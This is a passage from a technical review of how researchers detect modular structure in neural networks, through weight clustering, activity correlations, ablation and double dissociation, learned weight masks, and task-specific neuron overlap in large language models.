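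After pruning, networks on the second task had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. On the first task the difference was much smaller, 8.92 compared with 9.04. Pairs of clothing images gave a similar result, although there the networks on the second task had a higher absolute n-cut than those on the first.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, and the network had to count the lines. If one part of the network handled digits and another handled lines, the n-cut should have been lower for the mixture than for either task alone. It was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. This is weak evidence against separate parts because, as Filan and colleagues point out, the line pictures were highly artificial. But the two experiments together suggest that groups of weights can reflect parallel computation without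 each kind of input having its own group.

The groups depended on the networks learning something. Networks that failed to learn random labels for random images were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies. When the researchers cut the training set to 3,000 images and trained without dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy.

### Modularity Q and its faults

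The other common score is Q, the measure that Béna and Goodman used. The physicists Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman proposed it for networks of all kinds. In general form,

Q = sum over all groups of [share of link strength inside the group − (group's share of total volume)²].

The squared term is the share expected at random, given each neuron's total link strength. For k groups of equal volume, Q contains the same information as the n-cut, because

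Q = 1 − 1/k − n-cut/k.

If the 12 groups in the most separated digit networks had equal volumes, their Q would be about 0.22 out of a possible 0.92. Béna and Goodman found little specialisation in their two-group networks even when Q was above 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. The two kinds of network are too different to compare directly, but groupings as weak as those in the digit networks don't justify assuming that the groups have separate functions.

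Unlike the n-cut, Q can also be used to choose the number of groups. The researcher searches all possible divisions for the one with the highest Q. But the resulting number of groups can be wrong. Suppose a network contains 30 groups of five neurons. Every neuron is linked to the other four in its group, and single links of the same strength join the groups into a ring. The 30 groups are clearly separate and give a Q of 0.876, yet merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises Q to 0.888.

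This fault is called the resolution limit. As a network grows, the number of links expected by chance between two small groups falls, until even a single link exceeds it and merging the groups raises Q. In a ring of fewer than 22 groups, the same merger would lower Q, even though the groups and the links between them would be identical. A small group of arithmetic neurons could therefore appear as a separate module in a small network but as part of a larger module in a big one.

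The ring also illustrates a second fault, that many different divisions can have almost the same score. There are about 1.86 million ways to merge some neighbouring groups into pairs and leave the others alone, and all of them have a Q between 0.876 and 0.888. Two divisions share the highest score, because each group can pair with the neighbour on either side. A search algorithm returns only one division and may return a different one on another run. If borders move from run to run while the score stays the same, a researcher has little reason to treat them as borders in the network.

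### What drives a neuron and what it changes

A network's weights describe its connections, but not how it uses them. A strong weight from a neuron that is never active has no effect. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) therefore groups neurons by function, measured in two ways. "Upstream" measures compare what drives two neurons, and "downstream" measures compare what the neurons affect.

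A network's weights, responses and effects need not divide it into the same groups, even when the network is very simple. For example, a network could have four hidden neurons between two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, C and D. Neurons 1 and 2 receive only input A, and neurons 3 and 4 receive only input B. Neurons 1 and 3 affect only output C, and neurons 2 and 4 affect only output D.

Grouping the neurons by what drives them gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while grouping them by what they change gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both divisions are clean, but knowing a neuron's group in one doesn't help predict its group in the other. If the weights are all equal, they don't favour either division. The graph of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs is then a ring of eight points, which can be cut in half in four equally good ways. Two of these cuts divide the hidden neurons by what drives them, and the other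 two divide them by what they change.

Lange and colleagues wanted to know how real networks compare with this extreme case. They trained over 300 fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits and used four measures of similarity between neurons in the same layer:

- whether the activity of two neurons rises and falls together across images (upstream);
- whether the same small changes to the pixels affect both neurons (upstream);
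- whether the two neurons affect the ten output scores in the same way (downstream);
- whether the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the activity of the other (downstream).

They used each measure with and without a correction for neurons that vary or matter more than others, which gave eight versions. For each version they looked for the grouping with the highest Q.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. The same pattern appeared in wider and deeper networks. Training brought the two families slightly closer together, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already there in untrained networks, so learning does not explain it.

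Many groupings can have nearly the same Q, so two measures might favour different groupings only by chance. Lange and colleagues checked this by taking the best grouping under one measure and calculating its Q under another. If the disagreement were due to chance, that Q should still be high. The check confirmed the division between upstream and downstream measures.

The result is strong evidence that grouping by responses cannot substitute for grouping by effects, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence about whether networks in general have modules. Lange and colleagues note that recognising digits may not have a modular solution, and that the two families might agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

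Their results for dropout also complicate the earlier findings about weights. Dropout raised Q more than any other training method they tried in their basic networks, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of groups barely changed. They concluded that dropout makes the neurons within a group behave like copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another that has been silenced. The same effect may explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in the networks of Filan and colleagues. If so, a network can score better because it contains more spare copies, even if its division of labour is no clearer.

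### Testing the groups against random ones

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared groupings based on weights with groupings based on activity. For the activity-based groupings, the link between two neurons depended on how closely their activity rose and fell together. They split each group by layer and compared each part with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

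They first tested importance, measured as the accuracy lost when a group was ablated. The groupings contained more groups of high importance than random selection would produce, but the average group was not always more important than a random set. Ablating a typical group based on weights did roughly one and a half times as much damage as ablating a random set in VGG-16 on ImageNet, but only about half as much in the VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

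The second test was for coherence, meaning that the neurons in a group respond to related things. Hod and colleagues used an algorithm to create an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite all the neurons, they probably detect related features. In most networks, the groups passed this test more often than random sets did. However, the groups did not correspond to particular classes of image, such as cats or cars. Ablating a group usually damaged performance more evenly across classes than ablating a random set did.

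Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference in score between weight-based and activity-based groupings. The main exception was the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, where the artificial images excited activity-based groups about twice as strongly as random sets but had no such effect on weight-based groups. This test somewhat favours activity-based groups, because neurons that are active together on ordinary images are also likely to respond to the same artificial image.

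Similar scores do not mean that the two methods found the same groups. In the network with two inputs and two outputs, a division by responses and a division by effects would both score well on a suitable test, even though the two divisions have nothing in common. Scoring higher than random sets of neurons does not show that a group has a boundary either. If neurons varied smoothly from detecting straight edges to detecting curves, any narrow stretch of that continuum would be more coherent than neurons chosen at random. A better test would compare the groups with others of the same size whose borders had been moved slightly along the continuum. If the original borders were real, moving them should make the groups clearly less coherent.

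### Boundaries in correlated activity

The same problem arises in recurrent networks. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) asked whether the boundaries between modules matter in a network. They trained one network to decide which of two fluctuating stimuli had the higher average. They then correlated the activity of every pair of neurons and searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

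Tanner and colleagues found four modules. The activity of one followed the evidence for the first stimulus, and that of another followed the evidence for the second. The remaining two were active at the beginning and end of the network's required wait before answering. They also report that neurons in different modules contribute differently to the network's dynamics, and that the weights from the input neurons partly predict which module a neuron belongs to. This is some evidence that groupings by weights and by responses can overlap.

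This method can find separate groups even when the neurons form a continuum. Suppose each neuron's activity is the accumulated difference between the stimuli multiplied by a constant, and the constants are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The neurons then range from those that respond strongly in favour of one stimulus, through many that hardly respond, to those that respond strongly in favour of the other. Correlation ignores the size of a response, so any two neurons with constants of the same sign have a correlation of 1, and any two with opposite signs have a correlation of −1. The method would therefore find two perfect modules with a border at zero, separating neurons with constants of 0.01 and −0.01 that barely differ.

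Tanner and colleagues compared their modules with the results of principal component analysis, a standard method that assumes no boundaries and describes activity as a sum of patterns to which every neuron contributes by some amount. The average activity of the modules was highly correlated with the main patterns (0.89 on average in the decision task and 0.95 in a second task). The modules and the patterns therefore captured much of the same activity, so the fact that modules summarise the activity well is not evidence against a continuum. Tanner and colleagues suggest that whether such activity is modular may not be a well-posed question, because a network could behave in a modular way in some cases and not in others.

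### Choosing the number of groups

If a network had a definite number of modules, we might expect its clustering score to stand out when it was divided into that many groups. Filan and colleagues repeated some of their tests with fewer than 12 groups, which allows a check. The table shows the chance that a random step leaves its group in digit networks trained with dropout and pruning.

| Number of groups | Trained networks | Shuffled copies |
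|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 16% |
| 4 | 46% | 51% |
| 7 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 67% | 74% |
| 12 | 70% | 77% |

With two groups, the trained networks were no better separated than their shuffled copies. With four or more, they were better separated, and Filan and colleagues conclude that their results hold for any number of groups that is not too small or close to the number of neurons. The difference grows gradually and then levels off, so the table gives no reason to choose 7, 10 or 12 as the number of modules in these networks, although a test with more groups might still have found a better number.

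Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for modules in three versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to 7,000 texts from seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and writing. Their algorithm then sorted both neurons and texts into a chosen number of modules, so that each module's neurons responded strongly to its texts. It moved one neuron or text at a time to whichever module gave the best overall score.

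The modules looked meaningful whether Yu and colleagues asked for 10, 15 or 20. In the version with 3 billion parameters, modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared each time. Some modules seemed to split as the number rose. With 10 modules, one covered algorithmic programming, and with 20, separate modules covered debugging and software and systems. Similarly, modules for creative, formal and professional writing replaced the writing module. The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy of broad functions that contain narrower ones.

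Some of the apparent separation comes from the method. Yu and colleagues assigned every neuron to exactly one module, which they describe as a simplification that captures a neuron's main function, so the method could not have shown that most neurons take part in several. The score also rewarded modules of similar size, measured as the number of neurons multiplied by the number of texts. Going from 5 to 20 equal modules should divide this size by 16. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the balance score that measures it fell by a factor of 16.3. The algorithm therefore seems to have produced similarly even modules at every setting, although there is no reason for a language model's functions to be equal in size.

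The names of the modules are also weak evidence. Yu and colleagues gave another language model the texts that activated each module most strongly and asked it what the texts had in common. A language model will nearly always find something. When they asked for five modules, the descriptions included "short, direct queries" and text in languages other than English, which describe the prompts as much as the model's functions.

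A more objective test predicted the category of new texts from the average activity of each module. In the largest version, a simple classifier was right 60 per cent of the time with 5 modules, 75 per cent with 10, and 82 per cent with either 15 or 20. Guessing would give about 14 per cent, so the modules carry information about the type of text. But k-means reached 79 per cent with either 15 or 20 groups. If a different method of drawing the borders works nearly as well, most of the information does not depend on where the borders are. Yu and colleagues compared their method with other clustering algorithms, but not with shuffled activity, and they did not ablate the modules to see what each one affects.

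Modules could split into smaller ones in either a hierarchy or a continuum. Suppose the neurons lay evenly along a line from creative writing to programming, and an algorithm cut the line into equal pieces. Going from 10 pieces to 20 would cut each piece in half and keep all nine old borders. The result would look like a perfect hierarchy, with broad topics splitting into narrower ones, even though the line had no natural divisions.

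Going from 10 pieces to 15, however, would leave only four of the nine old borders in place on the continuous line. The other five would each fall in the middle of a new piece. In a true hierarchy, all nine would stay in place, since the five additional modules would come from splitting existing ones. Yu and colleagues base their hierarchy on the names of the modules and on plots of the neurons. Counting how many neurons stay together between 10 and 15 modules would be a better test, if the researchers also measured how much the modules change when the algorithm runs twice with the same number of modules.

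## What does it show if damage to one part spares the rest?

Grouping neurons by their weights or activity doesn't show what the network needs each group for. Disabling a group, known as ablation, tests this more directly. If the network then fails at arithmetic but not at grammar, a researcher may conclude that the group is an arithmetic module. Neuropsychologists have debated this kind of inference since the 1950s, because brain injuries can also impair one ability and spare another.

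### The inference from double dissociation

Damage that impairs one task and spares another is called a single dissociation. It may show only that the impaired task is harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with an injured knee who walks normally but cannot run. Both depend on the knee, but running strains it more.

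According to *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, can impair people's ability to tell things apart by sight. If they can still do so by touch, the visual ability may just be more vulnerable to damage. Teuber therefore also looked for damage elsewhere that impairs the ability by touch and spares it by sight. The two findings together are called a double dissociation. A difference in difficulty alone cannot easily explain them, because each task survives damage that impairs the other.

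Two patients with memory problems show how such cases can change a theory. A patient known as HM could no longer form long-term memories of new events after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, but he could still repeat six digits in order. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. HM's case fitted this theory, because he could have lost only the later stage. But another patient, KF, learned new material normally even though he could recall only the first of two digits. His case suggested that information can reach long-term memory by another route.

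Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" requires double dissociation. Davies argues that double dissociation is ordinary scientific evidence, which supports the existence of separate parts only if separate parts explain the results better than the alternatives.

Some of the assumptions behind this method are safer in artificial networks than in brains. Neuropsychologists must assume that both patients' minds were organised the same way before their injuries, and that the undamaged parts did not reorganise afterwards. A network researcher can damage two parts of the same network in turn, and the remaining weights stay the same unless she retrains it.

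### One system with two levels of damage

Two opposite dissociations can come from a single system if one case involves more damage than the other. Suppose that two tasks depend on the same neurons, but accuracy on task 1 stays high under light damage and then drops sharply, while accuracy on task 2 declines steadily.

| Neurons lost | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 70% |
| 80% | 5% | 20% |

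With light damage, the network does better on task 1 than on task 2, and with heavy damage the order reverses. This resembles a double dissociation, although the heavily damaged network is worse at both tasks than the lightly damaged one. The neuropsychologist Shallice, who analysed the problem in 1988, called such patterns resource artefacts.

Davies describes a stricter comparison, in which the first patient must do better than the second on task 1 and the second must do better than the first on task 2. Different amounts of damage to one shared resource cannot produce this pattern, because losing more of the resource never improves performance. Someone who ablates two groups of neurons should therefore compare the groups on each task, not just the tasks within each group.

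### Double dissociation without separate parts

Even a double dissociation does not require modules. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, notes that Shallice listed several kinds of non-modular system that can produce one, including overlapping processing regions, coupled systems and topographic maps, in which neighbouring places handle similar inputs.

One of Shallice's examples is the visual cortex, which contains a continuous map of the visual field. Damage at one point on the map leaves a blind spot at the corresponding point in the field. One patient might see normally 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and another might show the reverse. This is a clean double dissociation, but nobody would conclude that the brain has one module for 9 degrees and another for 15.

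The same can happen in a layer of 1,000 neurons. Suppose each neuron's contribution to arithmetic falls linearly from the first neuron to zero at the last, while its contribution to grammar rises linearly from zero at the first. The first 200 neurons then provide 36 per cent of the contribution to arithmetic and 4 per cent of the contribution to grammar. The figures are reversed for the last 200. Ablating each end in turn could produce a large double dissociation, even though no neuron differs much from its neighbours.

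Separate modules can also produce a double dissociation without either one being dedicated to a task. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use both modules. If one task relies more on the first module and the other relies more on the second, partial damage to the first module can impair a different task than partial damage to the second.

### Plaut's reading network

In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut used an artificial network to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". One patient could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Another could read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. Together, these results suggest separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

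Plaut used a network he had built with Shallice. It learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. As Bullinaria describes it, 32 neurons represented letters in particular positions, 98 represented features of meaning, and 61 represented speech sounds. A layer of 10 neurons connected spelling to meaning, and another connected meaning to sound. Two more groups of 10 "clean-up" neurons exchanged signals with the meaning and sound neurons. Activity circulated until it settled into a stable pattern, so the network could turn a rough version of a word's meaning into the correct one.

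The main difference between the two kinds of word was that concrete words had more features of meaning. Plaut removed connections at two places:

- Damage between the spelling neurons and the next layer mainly impaired abstract words.
- Damage to the connections with the clean-up neurons for meaning mainly impaired concrete words.

Concrete words depended more on the clean-up neurons because they have many features for these neurons to use. Abstract words have fewer features, so they relied more on the direct route from spelling. *Commentary on Thomas* gives the same explanation, and adds that by standard neuropsychological reasoning the result would count as evidence of a module for each kind of word.

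Whether the network lacks modules depends on the definition of "module". Plaut states in the abstract that the network has no separable components, but the clean-up neurons are a distinct part of the design. Bullinaria regards the dispute as one about the word "module", since the two parts clearly contribute differently to the two kinds of word. The double dissociation correctly revealed two parts that do different work. It would have misled anyone who concluded that one part handled concrete words and the other abstract words, because both kinds of word used both parts.

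Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network. It had 51 spelling neurons connected directly to 113 meaning neurons, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each version, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. They then measured how far the network's output was from the correct meaning.

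Damage to the connections among the meaning neurons almost always affected concrete words more. Damage between spelling and meaning usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite. The researchers count these mixed results as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. This standard is lenient, because one copy on each side is enough, however small the difference. The distance measure may also exaggerate errors on words with many features. If the output fell to zero, for example, such words would be farthest from their correct meanings.

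### Chance and the size of the network

If many networks are damaged, some will show opposite patterns of impairment by chance. Suppose that random ablations impair arithmetic and grammar equally on average, but the difference varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In 100 ablations, about two should impair arithmetic at least 10 points more than grammar, and about two should do the reverse. If someone reported only one of each, the pair would look like a strong double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) interprets the apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism in this way, as the two tails of a bell curve.

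Bullinaria replies that such accidents largely disappear in bigger networks. Each output neuron adds up positive and negative contributions from the layer before it. When he used 30 neurons in that layer, many individual contributions were larger than the total, so losing one could reverse the result. With 100 neurons, few were that large. He found that avoiding accidents can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of neurons for the task.

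In the larger networks, most double dissociations became single ones. Items that followed a regular pattern survived more damage than exceptions, and frequent items survived more than rare ones. Bullinaria found that a network without modules could produce a strong double dissociation, between frequent exceptions and rare regular items, but this came from a mixture of two influences that a researcher could control for. Nick Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on earlier simulations, concludes that double dissociation cannot, in general, reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that each case must be considered separately.

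The reply about size does not apply to gradients. Bullinaria's simulations mostly spread the damage over the whole network, so each lesion sampled the same mixture of neurons. On the gradient from arithmetic to grammar, the effect of damage depends on where it occurs. The first fifth of the neurons would provide 36 per cent of the contribution to arithmetic whether the layer contained a thousand neurons or a million.

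Testing more tasks makes a continuum harder to mistake for modules. If all 45 pairs of ten tasks show a large double dissociation, and the result repeats in networks trained from different starting weights, a broad gradient is an unlikely explanation, because tasks close together on it should fail together. A continuum could still produce the result if each task had a steep peak with little overlap, or if the chosen tasks happened to be far apart. Ten well-spaced points in the visual field would also give 45 double dissociations. The researcher therefore needs to include tasks that fall between the others, such as arithmetic problems written as stories.

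### Moving the damage

The most informative test is to damage points farther and farther from the centre of a region and see whether the effect drops abruptly, as at the border of a module, or gradually, as on a continuum.

The size of the ablated block affects whether a researcher can see the difference. The table shows how much of the total contribution to arithmetic each ablation removes in two layers of 1,000 neurons. In one layer, the first 500 neurons contribute equally to arithmetic and the rest contribute nothing. The other has the straight-line gradient.

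| Neurons ablated | Module with a border | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 40% | 36% |
| 401–600 | 20% | 20% |
| 801–1000 | 0% | 4% |
| 471–490 | 4% | 2.1% |
| 511–530 | 0% | 1.9% |

With blocks of 200 neurons, the two layers look almost the same. The middle block spans the module's border, so it has an intermediate effect even though no single neuron does. Blocks of 20 make the difference clear, but their effects are small, so measuring them takes many more test problems.

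Accuracy can also make a small difference between groups of neurons look like a sharp border. Suppose a network scores the correct answer 10 points above the next-best answer. Ablating neurons that contribute 9 points to that lead leaves the answer correct, while ablating neurons that contribute 11 makes it wrong. The contributions are similar, but accuracy on that problem is 100 per cent in the first case and zero in the second. Researchers should therefore also record how much the lead shrinks.

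### What replaces the missing activity

The result also depends on what the researcher puts in place of a neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6. It averages 4.2 across all texts and 5.5 across addition problems. It is 5.2 on 86 + 15 and 5.8 on 86 + 16. The table shows what happens to the neuron on 86 + 15 under four kinds of ablation.

| Replacement | New activation | Change | Information that remains |
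|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5.2 | none |
| Average over all texts | 4.2 | −1.0 | the neuron's usual level |
| Average over addition problems | 5.5 | +0.3 | that the text is an addition problem |
| Activation on 86 + 16 | 5.8 | +0.6 | whatever the two problems have in common |

Zero ablation makes the largest change, but it gives later layers a value they never received during training. If the network then fails, the cause may be that unfamiliar value rather than the loss of information about arithmetic. Such a failure is likely to affect many tasks, so zero ablation can make a specialised neuron look general.

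Mean ablation keeps the neuron's usual level, but the researcher has to choose which texts to average over. Averaging over all texts removes the signal that a problem involves addition, while averaging over addition problems keeps it. The mean can also be a value the neuron never takes, such as an average of 5 for a neuron that is always at either 0 or 10. Setting many neurons to their means at once may produce a combination that never occurs, even if each value is normal.

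Replacement ablation avoids this by copying activations from another input. If the researcher copies a whole layer from one text, the values at least do occur together. But the choice of text determines what the test can detect. Swapping 86 + 15 for 86 + 16, as Han and colleagues did, finds neurons that distinguish the two sums but misses neurons that respond to addition in general, because both problems activate them in the same way. Swapping in an ordinary sentence would find both kinds. The same region could therefore seem to have a sharp border under one replacement and a wide, gradual edge under another.

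### When later layers make up for the damage

If a network can still do a task after an ablation, the task may still normally depend on the ablated neurons, because later layers can compensate. Suppose neuron X normally adds 3 to the score of the correct answer. Neuron Y, in a later layer, adds whatever is missing, so its output is 3 minus X's output, or zero if X's output is above 3.

| Neurons set to zero | X | Y | Total contribution |
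|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| X | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either neuron alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Ablating both reveals their role, but a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs. Alternatively, she can set X to zero while holding Y at its original value of zero. The contribution then falls from 3 to 0, and this drop is the direct effect of X.

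Compensation complicates double dissociations because half of the evidence for them is that tasks survive damage. If grammar stays intact after the "arithmetic neurons" are ablated, those neurons may have no role in grammar, or other neurons may have taken over. This can happen even in a network with frozen weights, because the activity of the remaining neurons can still change after the damage.

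### Comparing with random damage

Almost any ablation does some harm if it is large enough. If ablating 50 "arithmetic neurons" lowers arithmetic accuracy by 12 points, the researcher needs to compare that drop with the effect of ablating random sets of 50. If the random sets lower accuracy by 11 points on average, the chosen neurons matter little more to arithmetic than a random set does.

The random sets should contain the same number of neurons as the chosen set, from the same layers, because layers differ in how much damage they can tolerate. Ideally, their neurons should also be about as active as the chosen ones, since silencing very active neurons usually has a larger effect. Hod and colleagues used 19 random sets, so a chosen set no different from the others would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage.

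The researcher should also choose the neurons using one set of problems and measure the damage on another. Otherwise, neurons that only happened to matter on the first set will look specialised. Even with this precaution, if disabling the chosen neurons does more damage than disabling random sets, that is not evidence of a border between units.

### Learning a mask for one function

All these tests begin with a group of neurons chosen in advance. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead used training to find the part of a network that performs a given function. They looked for sets of weights rather than neurons, because two functions can use the same neuron but different weights.

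They first trained a network on a full task and froze its weights. They then trained a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed, on only one part of the task, such as addition. For each weight, the algorithm learns a number l, which sets the probability of keeping the weight at σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). This probability starts at 0.9. At each step, the algorithm draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1, calculates

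s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)),

and keeps the weight if s is above 0.5.

The choice to keep or remove a weight has no useful gradient, so the algorithm adjusts l as if it had multiplied the weight by s. A penalty on high values of l leads the algorithm to remove weights that the function doesn't depend on. At the end, it keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. To set the penalty, the researchers trained a mask on the full task, raised the penalty until performance began to drop, and then lowered it slightly. In a test on image networks, two masks trained for the same function overlapped by about 93 per cent.

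Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties that a network built from reusable modules should have. It should use different weights for different functions, which they call specialisation, and the same weights whenever it performs the same function, which they call reuse. They treated both as matters of degree.

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which one to perform. To test reuse, they gave networks two separate additions, a + b and c + d, each with its own input and output neurons. A network could use fewer weights by performing both additions with the same mechanism.

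The researchers ran both tests on a feedforward network, in which signals pass through the layers once, and on an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. After finding the weights for one function, they removed those weights and tested the rest of the network. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 1 per cent.

| Weights removed | Feedforward: same function | Feedforward: other function | LSTM: same function | LSTM: other function |
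|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| Multiplication | 17% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| First sum (a + b) | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Second sum (c + d) | 21% | 92% | 2% | 99% |

Removing the weights for either sum left the other almost intact, so the two copies of addition showed a clean double dissociation. Addition and multiplication showed no such dissociation. In the feedforward network, removing the addition weights partly spared multiplication, but removing the multiplication weights ruined both. In the LSTM, either removal ruined both. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depended more on whether the functions shared inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions were.

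The weights for the two sums were separate but did the same job. A researcher who didn't know this might have looked for a difference in what the two parts computed. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers a part's function from a double dissociation.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that typical networks show specialisation but not reuse. Their evidence for specialisation is that addition and multiplication shared fewer weights in the middle layers than near the input and output, and that each mask worked only for its own function. The addition mask gave 100 per cent accuracy on addition and close to zero on multiplication in both networks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with the addition mask the feedforward network usually added the numbers even when the input specified multiplication. The mask may therefore have removed the weights that select the operation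 as well as those that multiply. Multiplication also used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing its weights did far more damage to the network.

The evidence against reuse is stronger. To check that the method could detect shared weights, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the middle layers had no information about which sum they were computing. The method then detected almost complete sharing. In another experiment, networks learned 11 tasks in sequence, each to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. Only the first layer needed to change each time, so the networks could have reused the later layers in full. Yet while there was enough free capacity, new tasks shared less than 20 per cent of their weights with earlier ones.

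Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks lack an easy way to send different inputs to the same mechanism. The weights that carry a signal to another part of the network also change it, so learning the function again elsewhere may be easier than delivering the input to the existing mechanism in the right form.

Their results also included a possible case of backup. In the networks with two sums, they removed one sum's weights from the middle layers but left the input and output layers complete. Accuracy stayed at around 90 per cent on both sums, including the one whose weights they had removed. When they also restricted the input and output layers to the weights that the full task needed, accuracy on that sum fell sharply, to 7 per cent in the feedforward network. The researchers could not explain the difference, but suggested that the network contained several subnetworks that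 could each solve the problem. If so, a mask would identify one way the network can perform the function, but would not rule out others.

The researchers found more specialisation in image networks than they expected, since such networks are supposed to rely on shared features. They trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one of its ten classes left out, but kept the output weights for that class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a simple network and by nearly 100 per cent in the deeper ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. But the errors also showed that classes shared some features. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, networks mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which often appear against a similar blue background.

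## Do large language models keep different kinds of task in separate neurons?

The networks in the mask experiments were small and learned only a few narrow functions, whereas large language models learn grammar, arithmetic and much else from the same body of text. Han and colleagues tested whether these models use different neurons for different kinds of task, and found some of the strongest evidence that they do.

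### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues tested six models, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on tasks from four domains. Each domain corresponds to a known network of regions in the human brain. They used 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 tasks about the physical world and 9 about people. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer. In one task about people, for example, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how he feels.

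The direct way to find the neurons that matter is to replace one neuron's activation at a time with its activation on the other problem in the pair. The models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each, so this would take over a million runs per pair. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements at once, using the score introduced earlier, which multiplies the difference between a neuron's two activations by its gradient. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original problem and 0.5 on the alternative, and its gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The method needs only one run on each problem and one backward pass, which gives every neuron's gradient.

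The estimate is exact only if the model's preference for the correct answer changes linearly between the two activations. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, write that a version of the method applied to connections is often inaccurate, so they average the gradient over several points between the two problems. Han and colleagues used the simple version but checked its results with real ablations.

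For every task, they kept the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. They compared these sets in pairs using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. In Mistral-Small, the smallest of the six models, each set contains 1,311 neurons. Two tasks from the same domain shared about 260 of them, and two tasks from different domains about 80.

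Han and colleagues ablated the top neurons for one task, such as addition, by replacing their activations while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table shows the results by domain.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on other tasks |
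|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The separation is clearest for language. For social reasoning, the difference between the two accuracy losses is not statistically significant. The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which has the largest effects and supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9.

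The size of the losses depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Substituting activations from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues replaced the activations in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with averages instead, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 points to 1.8. Ablation still did more damage within domains than across them. But the model could do most of the physical tasks without the information in these neurons, so it also handles such tasks elsewhere.

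### What the top 0.1 per cent leaves out

Two random sets of this size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05 per cent. So although the domains are distinct, tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as chance would predict. Part of the reason may be that the top neurons for all three kinds of reasoning lie in the same middle-to-late layers. But even if all the important neurons lay in a tenth of the network, random sets from that tenth would have an index of only about 0.5 per cent, far below the observed 3.0 per cent.

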